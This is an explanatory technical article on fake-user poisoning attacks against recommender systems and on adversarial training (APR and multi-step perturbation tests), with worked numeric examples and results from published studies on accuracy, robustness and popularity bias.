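# Adversarial and robust training of recommender models

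## How recommender models learn and how fake users affect them

A recommender system selects the few items a user will probably want from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops, video platforms and news sites run such systems, and most of these systems learn from recorded user behaviour. On an open site, anyone can add to that record. A seller can register a batch of accounts and use them to buy their own product. This changes the data the system learns from, and the system may then recommend the product to people with no connection to the seller. Researchers call this fake-user injection, a shilling attack or a poisoning attack.

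*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the defences into two families. Filtering removes suspicious data before training. Robust training changes the training procedure so that any remaining bad data do less harm. One form of robust training, adversarial training, deliberately disturbs the model or its data during training, very often by making a small change to the model's internal numbers. It is not obvious that a model hardened in this way also resists fake users, and much of the research on robust recommenders addresses that question.

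### Learning from clicks

Collaborative filtering recommends items to one user based on the recorded behaviour of many, assuming that people who agreed in the past will continue to agree. The record usually consists of implicit feedback, meaning clicks, views or purchases that a server logs automatically and the operator interprets as signs of preference. Implicit feedback does not record dislikes, and Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *BPR* that a missing purchase may mean either that the user does not want the item or that they have not bought it yet.

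Matrix factorization (MF) is the simplest model in wide use. It learns an embedding, which is a short list of numbers, for every user and every item. It scores a user-item pair by the dot product of their embeddings, multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and a user, Ana, has the embedding (2, 1). A thriller at (0.8, 0.4) scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 for her. A cookbook at (0.3, 0.4) scores 1.0, and an obscure memoir at (0.2, 0.3) scores 0.7. Ana has already bought the thriller, so the system leaves it out and ranks the cookbook first and the memoir second.

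The embeddings come from training, and here the missing dislikes cause trouble. A model fitted to predict 1 for every purchase and 0 for everything else would learn to give a 0 to exactly the items it should later recommend. Rendle and colleagues' answer, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), compares items in pairs. For each user *u* it takes an item *i* that the user chose and an item *j* that the user did not, and asks only that the first score higher. With $\hat{x}_{ui}$ for the score, the BPR loss is

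$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where Θ stands for all the embeddings and the last term keeps them from growing too large. For Ana, the thriller and the cookbook, the gap is 1.0 and the loss about 0.31. Equal scores would give 0.69, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the gap widens.

Training draws one such triple at a time and takes a small step that lowers its loss. Write $w_u$, $h_i$ and $h_j$ for the three embeddings, α for the step size and $g = 1-\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})$, which is large when the model has the order wrong. Leaving out the size penalty, the step is

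$$w_u \leftarrow w_u + \alpha g\,(h_i-h_j), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha g\,w_u, \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j - \alpha g\,w_u$$

So the chosen item moves in the direction of the user who chose it, and the other item moves the opposite way.

LightGCN, the second model in most robustness tests, adds one operation. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, draw users and items as a graph, with a link for every recorded interaction, and repeatedly replace each embedding by a weighted sum of its neighbours':

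$$e_u^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\,e_i^{(l)}$$

$N_u$ is the set of items linked to user *u*, and $N_i$ is the set of users linked to item *i*. The same rule applies to items, with the roles of users and items swapped. The final embedding is the average over all rounds, including the starting one, and the score is again a dot product. The model has no more trainable parameters than MF, and with no rounds it is plain MF. On three public datasets, its recall (the share of a user's held-out items that the model recovers) was about 16 per cent higher than that of NGCF, its more elaborate predecessor.

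### How a fake profile reaches a genuine user

The effect of a fake profile is easy to see in older systems, which compared users directly. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues give a toy example in which the system predicts how a reader, Alice, will rate a book by using the rating from the user most like her. That user gave the book 0.0, so the system would not recommend it. An attacker then adds five profiles that imitate existing users but rate the book 1.0. One of them matches Alice better than any genuine user, so her predicted rating rises from 0.0 to 1.0.

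In MF, users influence each other through the item embeddings rather than through direct comparison. In Ana's example, we now add a fake account whose profile contains the thriller (an ordinary item) and the memoir (the target). The account's embedding starts at (0, 0), and α is 1.

1. Training compares the thriller with the cookbook for the fake account. Both score zero, so *g* is 0.5, and the account moves to 0.5 × (0.5, 0) = (0.25, 0). The books stay where they are, because their steps are multiples of an embedding that was still zero. The fake account now points in roughly the same direction as Ana, simply because it shares a purchase with her.
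2. Training compares the memoir with the cookbook. Now *g* is about 0.51, and the memoir moves along the fake account's embedding to (0.33, 0.30) while the cookbook moves back to (0.17, 0.40).
3. The system scores Ana's books again. The memoir has risen from 0.70 to 0.95 and the cookbook has fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, so the memoir heads her list.

Neither Ana's record nor her embedding has changed. The step size is exaggerated (He and colleagues trained with 0.001), and in a real catalogue the comparison items vary from step to step, so most of the lasting movement is in the target item. Genuine data also work against the attack, because the memoir drops a little each time training compares it with Ana's thriller. But BPR never compares the memoir with the cookbook for Ana, since she has bought neither, and the attacker wants to reverse the order of those two.

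In LightGCN there is a second route. Ana links to the thriller, the thriller to the fake account and the fake account to the memoir, so after three rounds of averaging a part of the memoir's embedding sits inside Ana's. He and colleagues worked out how strongly one user *v* shapes another user *u* after two rounds:

$$c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

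The sum runs over the items the two users have in common. It is why the model works so well for honest users, but it does not distinguish an honest *v* from an invented one. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) plots a real example of such a three-link path. A user whose behaviour the model had fitted closely ended up with a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the target item, compared with 0.53 for a user it had fitted poorly.

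### The attacker and the four standard attacks

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Wang and colleagues distinguish vendors who want to promote or demote particular items from rival platforms that want to spoil the recommendations as a whole. Researchers mostly test promotion. They usually assume that the attacker cannot see inside the model (a "black-box" attack) but can see many or all of the recorded interactions, which is reasonable where ratings are public. The attacker can create only a limited number of fake accounts, each with a profile short enough not to stand out.

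Fake users affect a recommender when the operator next trains it on data that includes them. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) note in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* that manipulating a recommender after training would require breaking into genuine users' accounts, which an attacker using fake users doesn't need to do.

Four attacks recur in the experiments. The two older ones follow a fixed rule regardless of which algorithm the victim runs. In the random attack, which Lam and Riedl (2004) studied in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, the fake profiles combine the target item with arbitrary filler items. In the bandwagon attack, the filler items are popular ones, so the fake profiles overlap with many genuine users' profiles.

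The two newer attacks treat the content of the fake profiles as an optimisation problem. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) present the DP ("data poisoning") attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They look for the profiles that get the target recommended to the most genuine users, within limits on the number of fake accounts and the length of each profile. Nobody can solve this problem exactly at realistic sizes, so they approximate it with a stand-in model of their own. In one test on the music dataset Last.fm, fake accounts amounting to 5 per cent of users made unpopular targets reach about 52.6 times as many genuine users as before. The attack was nearly as effective with partial knowledge of the ratings. On the film dataset MovieLens-1M, the target reached 0.99 per cent of users when the attacker saw every rating and 0.92 per cent when the attacker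 saw only 30 per cent of them.

The Rev attack (for "revisiting"), by Tang and colleagues, nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains a stand-in model on genuine and fake data together, and the outer one adjusts the fake data according to the result. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier optimised attacks left out the effect of the fake data on the trained parameters and so understated the threat. They also warn that an attack that works on the stand-in may not work on a different type of victim model.

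### What a test can change

Experimenters who call a model robust may have changed quite different things.

| What the test changes | Real event it stands for |
|---|---|
| The embeddings, after training | None that an outside user can bring about directly; a proxy for the after-effects of bad data |
| Nothing (clean data) | Ordinary operation with no attack |
| The reliability of genuine users' clicks | Accidental clicks, or gifts bought for someone with other tastes |
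| The set of users | Someone registers fake accounts |

*Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), distinguishes natural noise from malicious attacks. Misclicks are natural noise and are scattered across the catalogue without any aim, while the fake profiles in an attack all contain the same target item. Denoising methods, which remove or down-weight unreliable interactions, start from the problem of natural noise, and their success with it does not show that they work against attacks.

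The embedding test differs from the others because a person who registers accounts cannot edit an embedding directly. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe such perturbations as a way to simulate the effects of malicious attacks, with APR (Adversarial Personalized Ranking) as the founding example. The simulation is partly realistic, since Ana's fake account worked by displacing the memoir's embedding. But that displacement favoured one item, as Ana wanted, whereas an embedding test usually looks for the small change that most damages the ranking of items users really chose. Protection against that kind of change may or may not help against a displacement like Ana's.

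### Measuring recommendation quality and attack success

To measure quality, experimenters hide some of each user's interactions, train on the rest and check whether the hidden items come back. Let $L_u^k$ be the top *k* recommendations for user *u* and $H_u$ the user's hidden items. The hit ratio is the share of all hidden items that the lists recover:

$$\text{HR@}k=\frac{\sum_{u}|L_u^k\cap H_u|}{\sum_{u}|H_u|}$$

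Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also rewards placing them high. In its usual form, with $y_{u,r}=1$ if the item in position *r* is a hidden one and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k} y_{u,r}/\log_2(r+1)}{\sum_{r=1}^{\min(k,|H_u|)}1/\log_2(r+1)}$$

A user with a single hidden item contributes 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes third.

The target hit ratio measures the attack. For a set *T* of target items, with *U* the genuine users and $U_t$ those among them who had already interacted with target *t*,

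$$\text{T-HR@}k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{|\{u\in U\setminus U_t:\ t\in L_u^k\}|}{|U\setminus U_t|}$$

A lower T-HR@50 is better for the defender, and the values tend to look tiny. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues added 1 per cent of fake users to promote five items that had appeared in nobody's top 50. Against undefended MF on Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places, the Rev attack reached a T-HR@50 of 0.246 per cent, or about 73 of the 29,858 users for each target. Against LightGCN it reached 0.718 per cent. Optimised attacks were not always stronger than simple ones. On LightGCN, the simple bandwagon attack scored 0.639 per cent, while the optimised DP attack scored only 0.231 per cent.

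An operator who tracked only quality measures would miss most of the effect of fake users, as Lam and Riedl showed in 2004 on a dataset of 7,463 film raters. A hundred fake users, whose ratings imitated each film's average, raised the mean error of predicted ratings by only 0.019 on a five-point scale, but they raised the number of target films in a typical user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5, out of 22 targets.

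A low T-HR is not enough on its own either, since a useless system can achieve it. A shop that showed every customer the same fifty best-sellers would have a T-HR@50 of zero for any obscure target, but its recommendations would not be personalised. An evaluation of a defence therefore needs both T-HR and recommendation quality. Quality must also be measured after training on clean data, because the defence can affect recommendations every day, even when there is no attack.

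## Tests that perturb the learned embeddings

Adversarial training came to recommenders from image recognition, where researchers had found that a change to a photograph too slight for a person to see could make a good classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Training on altered photographs made classifiers more resistant to such changes. The method does not carry over directly to recommenders, because their only inputs are user and item ID numbers. An ID can't be changed slightly, since user 4,018 may have nothing in common with user 4,017. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) therefore perturbs the embeddings, which are continuous. Its training method is called APR, and later work followed its way of testing.

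### Finding a harmful perturbation

Take a trained model and freeze its embeddings, written $\hat\Theta$. A perturbation Δ adds a small vector to each user's and each item's embedding. The worst perturbation is the one that raises the BPR loss most while keeping every one of these vectors no longer than the perturbation budget ε:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_{\text{BPR}}(\hat\Theta+\Delta)$$

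Finding the exact maximum is intractable even for MF, because the score multiplies two embeddings that are both changing. He and colleagues use a shortcut from image research, the fast gradient method, which treats the loss as a sloping plane around the current embeddings. On a plane, the steepest direction at the start is the steepest direction everywhere, so the best move is a single step of length ε straight uphill:

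$$\Delta_{\text{adv}} = \epsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\lVert\Gamma\rVert}, \qquad \Gamma=\frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}(\hat\Theta+\Delta)}{\partial\Delta}$$

Γ is the gradient, and the division by its length happens separately for each embedding. For MF and a single training triple, with $w_u$, $h_i$ and $h_j$ again standing for the user, the chosen item and the other item, the three steps are

$$\Delta_u=-\epsilon\,\frac{h_i-h_j}{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert},\qquad \Delta_i=-\epsilon\,\frac{w_u}{\lVert w_u\rVert},\qquad \Delta_j=+\epsilon\,\frac{w_u}{\lVert w_u\rVert}$$

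The perturbation reverses the direction of a BPR training step, moving the chosen item away from the user instead of towards them. A training step shrinks once the model ranks the pair of items correctly, but the perturbation always has the maximum size allowed.

Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0), an item she chose has (0.6, 0.2) and an item she did not choose has (0.4, 0.5). The scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. The two items differ by (0.2, −0.3), a vector of length 0.361. Perturbing only the user, with ε = 0.5, therefore shifts her embedding by −0.5 × (0.2, −0.3) / 0.361 = (−0.277, 0.416), to (0.723, 0.416). The scores become 0.517 and 0.497, which reduces the margin to about 0.02 and raises the loss to 0.683, close to the 0.693 that tied scores would give. If the items are perturbed as well, the chosen one moves to (0.1, 0.2) and the other to (0.9,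 0.5). The margin is then −0.70, so the model ranks the item she did not choose above the one she chose.

A random step of the same length would usually do much less harm. Most of these experiments use 64-dimensional embeddings, and in 64 dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to the harmful direction. On average, only about a tenth of its length affects the margin, and half the time the effect is in the user's favour.

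### Training against the perturbation

APR adds the loss under perturbation to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{APR}}(\Theta)=L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta_{\text{adv}})$$

Here λ is the weight of the second term and no longer, as in the BPR formula, the weight of the size penalty. With λ = 0 only ordinary training remains, and *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) accordingly describes APR as a generalisation of BPR. Because Δ maximises the same quantity that Θ minimises, the whole procedure is a game between two players:

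$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)$$

In practice the two players take turns, and each makes only one move at a time.

1. Train the model with BPR alone until it has mostly converged. He and colleagues gave this stage 1,000 passes through the data.
2. Draw a triple at random and compute its perturbation from the current embeddings.
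3. Hold the perturbation fixed and take one training step that lowers both losses together.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when accuracy on a validation set no longer improves.

Write *g* as before for the quantity that is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order, and *g′* for the same quantity after the perturbation. Without the size penalty, the training step is

$$w_u \leftarrow w_u+\alpha\big[g\,(h_i-h_j)+\lambda g'\,(h_i+\Delta_i-h_j-\Delta_j)\big]$$

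$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\alpha\big[g\,w_u+\lambda g'\,(w_u+\Delta_u)\big],\qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j-\alpha\big[g\,w_u+\lambda g'\,(w_u+\Delta_u)\big]$$

In the example, the ordinary half of this step moves the chosen item along the user's own embedding, (1, 0), and so changes only the item's first number. But the chosen item is weaker in its second number, which is 0.2 against the other item's 0.5. The user's embedding gives that number no weight, while the perturbed embedding, (0.723, 0.416), does, so the second half of the step raises it. With only the user perturbed, α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the chosen item moves to (0.68, 0.22) and the other to (0.32, 0.48). BPR alone would have left the second numbers at 0.2 and 0.5, however many times it trained on this triple with the user at (1, 0).

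He and colleagues begin with ordinary training in step 1 because they reason that perturbations are useful only once a model has begun to overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training data. Before that point, they argue, ordinary training finds better embeddings on its own. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, call this stage indispensable for their version of the method and warn that adversarial training from the start slows convergence.

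In practice, training uses batches of 512 triples. The same item may be the chosen item in some triples and the unchosen item in others, so the program sums the item's gradients over the batch before scaling the total to length ε. He et al. chose ε = 0.5 and λ = 1 for all their datasets. With ε below 0.1, the model behaved much like ordinary MF, and with ε above 1, the perturbations ruined training.

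### Results with a single step

He and colleagues used three public datasets: ratings of businesses on Yelp, images saved on Pinterest and check-ins on Gowalla. Each has between 0.7 and 1.5 million interactions. They hid one interaction per user and measured NDCG@100 before and after perturbing the learned embeddings.

On Gowalla, with ε = 0.4, random perturbations lowered NDCG@100 by 1.6 per cent and adversarial ones lowered it by 21.2 per cent. At ε = 1, adversarial perturbations lowered it by 55.4 per cent, but the model still ordered most training pairs correctly, and its accuracy on them fell by only 5.1 per cent. NDCG@100 can fall much further than pairwise accuracy because it counts only the top 100 items. An item that slips from 50th to 1,000th place among Gowalla's 52,400 still ranks above 98 per cent of the others, but it no longer contributes to NDCG@100.

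After APR the same kind of perturbation did far less damage. The table gives the percentage of NDCG that each model lost.

| Budget in the test | Model | Yelp | Pinterest | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | MF | 22.1 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| ε = 0.5 | APR | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| ε = 1 | MF | 42.7 | 25.1 | 53.0 |
| ε = 1 | APR | 12.5 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| ε = 2 | MF | 63.8 | 55.7 | 78.0 |
| ε = 2 | APR | 31.0 | 23.4 | 29.2 |

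(The figure for undefended MF on Gowalla at ε = 1 differs slightly from the 55.4 per cent in the first experiment.) APR still protects the models above the training budget of 0.5, but less well. At four times that budget, the APR models lose 23 to 31 per cent.

Some of this protection may come from scale. He and colleagues noticed that APR makes the embeddings longer, and a perturbation of fixed length matters less to a long embedding than to a short one. Doubling every embedding in the worked example raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.8, and the same perturbation of the user then cuts it to 0.44 instead of 0.02. Yet the doubled model ranks every item as before, so its recommendations are no more robust. He and colleagues answer that APR must do more than stretch the embeddings, because it also improved recommendations without any perturbation, which stretching cannot do. This is a good argument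 that scale isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in the table comes from scale. A budget set as a fraction of each embedding's length would have been a fairer comparison.

The same method also works on other continuous parts of a recommender. Tang and colleagues applied it to a model that scores products partly by their pictures. They perturbed the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each picture, because perturbing the pixels would have required running gradients back through the whole network at every step. On Amazon data with a budget of 0.1, the perturbation lowered NDCG@10 by 30.4 per cent without adversarial training and by 5.3 per cent with it. On Pinterest the losses were 11.9 and 6.2 per cent respectively. This test is closer to what an outsider could do, because sellers choose their own product pictures, but it measures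 the overall loss of accuracy rather than the promotion of one product.

*Band Together* (2026) tests promotion attacks on recommenders that combine several kinds of content. It tries training budgets from 2.5 to 10 per cent against single-step attacks in the same range. Larger training budgets reduced the attacks' gains, but settings of the method that gave better recommendations were typically more vulnerable.

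### Results with many steps

A single step relies on the loss being linear in the embeddings, and in MF it is not. When all three embeddings in the example moved at once, their effects partly cancelled, because the user's step was the worst one for the items' old positions, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5). Recomputing the gradient after the items have moved to (0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5) gives a more harmful direction for the user, and a step that way moves her to (1.47, 0.18). The margin falls to −1.23, compared with −0.70 after the single step, although no perturbation is longer than 0.5.

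In image recognition such repeated attacks had already proved much stronger than single-step ones. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, observed that research on recommenders had nevertheless relied almost entirely on the single step, both to train models and to test them. They re-tested APR with many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

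$$\Theta_l=\text{Clip}_{\Theta,\epsilon}\Big\{\Theta_{l-1}+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\,\frac{\Pi}{\lVert\Pi\rVert}\Big\}$$

Π is the gradient at the current, already perturbed embeddings. The clipping operation keeps each number in an embedding within ε of its original value. The two variants were the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the unperturbed embeddings, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point near them.

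Anelli and colleagues used listening records from LastFM (2,847 users and 33,164 items) and film ratings from MovieLens-1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films). They trained ordinary MF for 2,000 passes. For the APR model, they took the same MF after 1,000 passes and trained it adversarially for another 1,000. With ε = 0.5, the nDCG@10 scores were as follows.

| Dataset | Model | No perturbation | One step | Many steps, BIM | Many steps, PGD |
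|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | MF | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| LastFM | APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens-1M | MF | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens-1M | APR | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The many-step figures are averages over different numbers of steps, so they mix mild early perturbations with severe later ones. Results at individual step counts are clearer. On LastFM, PGD reduced the accuracy of undefended MF to 0.0080 after 25 steps and 0.0051 after 50. At about 25 steps, its recommendations were no better than random. The APR model's accuracy was 0.145 after 20 steps, 0.115 after 30 and 0.111 after 50. By then it had lost more than half its accuracy, compared with 11 per cent in the single-step test, but it was still well above random.

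APR therefore protects against a perturbation it did not train on, though how much depends on the dataset. On LastFM, the APR model keeps about 43 per cent of its accuracy under PGD, while undefended MF keeps 5 per cent. On MovieLens-1M, the shares are 50 and 38 per cent. PGD's random start made no clear difference on either dataset, although PGD is the stronger method against image classifiers.

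ε limits different things in the two tests, although Anelli and colleagues present the comparison as one step against many at the same budget. In the single-step test, it limits the length of each embedding's perturbation. In the many-step test, it limits the change to each of the embedding's 64 numbers separately, so ε = 0.5 would allow an embedding to move a distance of up to 4. If the gradient is scaled for each embedding, as in APR, every step has length 0.125, so 25 steps can move an embedding up to 3.1, about six times the single-step limit.

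The same problem affects their finding that 25 small steps with ε of about 0.1 do as much damage as one step with ε = 0.5. They conclude that the iterative method needs only a fifth of the budget. Yet 25 steps of 0.025 can add up to a perturbation of length 0.625, which is more than the single step's 0.5. Recomputing the gradient surely helps, as it did in the worked example, where the perturbations were equally long. But these experiments do not show how much of the extra damage comes from better directions and how much from longer perturbations.

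Software defaults also affect the comparison. Elliot, a framework for evaluating recommenders, includes both tests, and its documentation gives a default step size of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. With this default, adding steps does not by itself increase the total distance, so results at 20 and 200 steps are easier to compare.

The effect of the perturbation also varies with item popularity. In *MSAP*, the 2021 version of the study, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues divided the items into four groups by popularity. On MovieLens-1M, BIM reduced the APR model's nDCG to zero for the three less popular groups and from 0.334 to 0.198 for the most popular one. So the half of its accuracy that the model kept came almost entirely from recommending popular films correctly, which a model can do with little knowledge of the individual user.

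The damage also depends on the amount of data per user and item. Anelli and colleagues produced denser versions of each dataset by removing users and items with few interactions. PGD reduced the nDCG of undefended MF by 43.8 per cent on a sparse version of MovieLens-1M, with records for 5 per cent of all possible user-film pairs, and by 28.9 per cent on a denser one, with records for 14 per cent. Density made much less difference with APR. Most real catalogues are far sparser than either version (Gowalla has records for 0.04 per cent of pairs).

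### What a perturbed embedding stands for

Anelli and colleagues test whether training has produced embeddings so sensitive that a small shift ruins the recommendations. They suggest that such a shift might occur when the operator updates the model to include new users or products, and they say explicitly that the test does not represent an intruder who changes the model's parameters. One of the same researchers also presents the experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021). The thesis uses them to illustrate a threat to "availability", in which a malicious user tries to make the recommendations useless. Such a user would need access to the model itself to carry out the perturbation as tested.

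He and colleagues, by contrast, used perturbations mainly to improve accuracy on new data, and they call research on injected user profiles "orthogonal" to their own. They reason that a model that depends on the exact position of its embeddings has probably fitted noise. In current terms, such a model sits in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply in some directions, and training under perturbation moves it to a flatter region.

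*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) uses worst-case perturbations for this purpose in federated recommenders, which learn without collecting users' data in one place. For an existing model, FedNCF, on the film dataset FilmTrust, it reports an average loss of about 0.22 at a perturbation size of 0.1 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ at a size of 1. A model that looks stable at one perturbation size may be unstable at another, so testing at a single value of ε reveals little about its stability.

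The tests give only indirect evidence about ordinary updates. Nobody chooses the shift that an update causes, and random shifts did little harm in the 2018 experiments. But updates are not random either, because new interactions with the same item tend to pull its embedding in similar directions. Neither research team retrained a model with new users to measure how far the embeddings moved and in which direction. Testing the worst perturbation of a given length would avoid this problem, because a model that stays accurate under it would stay accurate under all others of that length. However, the re-test showed that a single step does not find the worst perturbation, and many steps only come closer to it.

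When fake users shift an item's embedding, the direction of the shift matters more than its length. In the earlier example of Ana and the fake account, the memoir moved only 0.13, about a quarter of the usual budget of 0.5, yet it rose to the top of her list. Promoting one item pushes each of the others down by at most one place, which hardly changes NDCG@100, so a model could pass every test in this section and still recommend the memoir.

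## Tests on clean data: accuracy, popular items and training cost

Defences affect a recommender even when it is not under attack. In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as Merra notes. Recommenders tend to gain accuracy instead. On clean Gowalla data, Zhang and colleagues measured an HR@20 of 11.35 per cent for MF and 13.06 per cent for MF trained with APR.

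The contrast is partly due to the methods. Training a classifier on altered photographs may stop it from using patterns that are useful but easy to disturb, whereas APR perturbs only the embeddings and leaves the data unchanged. In image research, APR more closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, a 2021 method that perturbs a network's parameters during training and also tends to raise accuracy.

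### Overfitting as the explanation

An MF model has a great deal of room to overfit. With 64 numbers per embedding, the 2018 Gowalla model had 6.8 million numbers to learn from 1.25 million check-ins. He and colleagues argue that APR works as regularisation, meaning a restraint on overfitting. BPR already has one such restraint, the penalty on the size of the embeddings, but APR's is of a different kind. For one triple, and for small perturbations, the loss under attack is roughly

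$$L(\Theta+\Delta_{\text{adv}})\approx L(\Theta)+\epsilon\,g\,\big(\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert+2\lVert w_u\rVert\big)$$

The added term also penalises long embeddings, but it is multiplied by *g*, which is close to zero once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. A model can therefore reduce the term by widening its margins, even if the embeddings grow. In the earlier worked example, with only the user perturbed, making every embedding four times as long would reduce the term from 0.081 to 0.028. This fits He and colleagues' observation that APR lengthened the embeddings during training and the size penalty shortened them.

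Three results from He and colleagues support the overfitting explanation. First, after 1,000 passes with BPR, further BPR training barely helped, whereas switching to APR raised the best HR@100 on Yelp from 0.172 to 0.188. Second, APR beat MF by 11.2 per cent on average even though they had tuned MF's size penalty, so the penalty alone had not prevented the overfitting. Third, the gains were smaller for models with short embeddings, which have less capacity to overfit. An APR model with 32 numbers per embedding did better than ordinary MF with 64 on all three datasets.

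If overfitting is the cause, APR should also help less when each embedding has more data. As a rough check, the table lists each dataset's interactions divided by its number of users and items, alongside the relative gain from APR on MF. The figures come from He and colleagues (2018), Anelli and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2024).

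| Year | Dataset | Interactions per embedding | Measure | Gain from APR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Gowalla | 12 | HR@100 | 13.6 |
| 2018 | Yelp | 14 | HR@100 | 9.5 |
| 2018 | Pinterest | 23 | HR@100 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | LastFM | 26 | Recall@10 | 14.9 |
| 2020 | MovieLens-1M | 103 | Recall@10 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | Gowalla | 15 | Recall@20 | 6.6 |
| 2023 | Amazon-Book | 21 | Recall@20 | 15.0 |
| 2023 | Yelp2018 | 22 | Recall@20 | 13.9 |
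| 2023 | MovieLens-1M | 101 | Recall@20 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Gowalla | 15 | HR@20 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | Yelp2018 | 22 | HR@20 | 8.8 |
| 2024 | MIND (news) | 116 | HR@20 | 1.2 |

With more than 100 interactions per embedding, the gains are between 1.2 and 4.3 per cent. With fewer, they are between 5.6 and 15.0 per cent, with no clear order among them. This broadly fits the explanation, but the pattern is fragile. In the 2023 experiments, recall@10 rose by 11.5 per cent on MovieLens-1M, more than on Gowalla.

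The size of a gain also depends on how well the researchers trained the ordinary model. Anelli and colleagues trained their MF without a size penalty, which leaves more overfitting for APR to correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Gowalla, MF had an NDCG@20 of 7.16 per cent on clean data and 8.17 per cent when the training set included the DP attack's fake users. Fake users should not improve the ranking of genuine choices, so the two models may have had different settings or stopped at different points in training. APR's NDCG gain over MF is 49 per cent on clean data and 30 per cent under the DP attack.

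In *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, ordinary MF reached an NDCG@20 of 14.0 per cent on a Gowalla dataset. Zhang and colleagues obtained only 10.6 per cent with APR on a Gowalla dataset with the same numbers of users, places and check-ins. The teams split the data separately and may have calculated NDCG@20 differently, but the gap suggests that ordinary choices about training and evaluation could easily matter as much as the adversarial term.

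### Fewer items, and more popular ones

Accuracy measures do not show which items a model recommends. Merra counted 16 papers from 2018 to 2021 that proposed recommenders trained with APR, and argued that researchers had overlooked APR's effect on popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes justify.

BPR itself tends to raise the scores of popular items. Each training step moves an item the user chose towards that user and a comparison item away. Popular items are chosen more often, but training draws comparison items evenly from the catalogue. In one pass through the 2018 Gowalla data, each place is the comparison item about 24 times on average. A place with 500 check-ins therefore moves towards users 500 times and away from them about 24 times, while a place with 10 check-ins moves towards them 10 times and away about 24 times. The steps point towards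 different users, but the parts that those users' embeddings have in common add up, which raises the popular place's score for many people who have never been there.

The steps soon become small under BPR. Merra found that after a few passes *g* was below 0.01 for more than 85 per cent of the triples in an Amazon dataset and for 65 per cent in MovieLens-100K. APR then perturbs the embeddings, which makes the pairs harder to rank, so the steps grow again in the same unequal proportions. From a formal analysis of the updates, Merra concludes that APR amplifies popularity bias more than BPR does when a few items receive most of the interactions.

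Merra tested this with MF on five public datasets, including the two just mentioned, using top-50 lists. APR consistently worsened popularity bias and reduced novelty (how far the recommendations go beyond well-known items) and coverage (how many different items appear across all users' lists).

Anelli and colleagues measured how many different items appeared in users' top-10 lists before any perturbation. On LastFM, the lists contained 6,220 of the 33,164 items with MF and 3,847 with APR. On MovieLens-1M, they contained 2,247 of the 3,706 films with MF and 1,486 with APR.

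Coverage counts an item recommended once the same as one recommended a thousand times. Shannon entropy, which Anelli and colleagues also report, accounts for how evenly the recommendations are spread. On LastFM it fell from 11.35 to 9.98 bits, which is equivalent to going from about 2,600 equally recommended items to about 1,000. On MovieLens-1M the equivalent drop is from about 790 items to about 320. Entropy therefore shows much greater concentration than coverage does.

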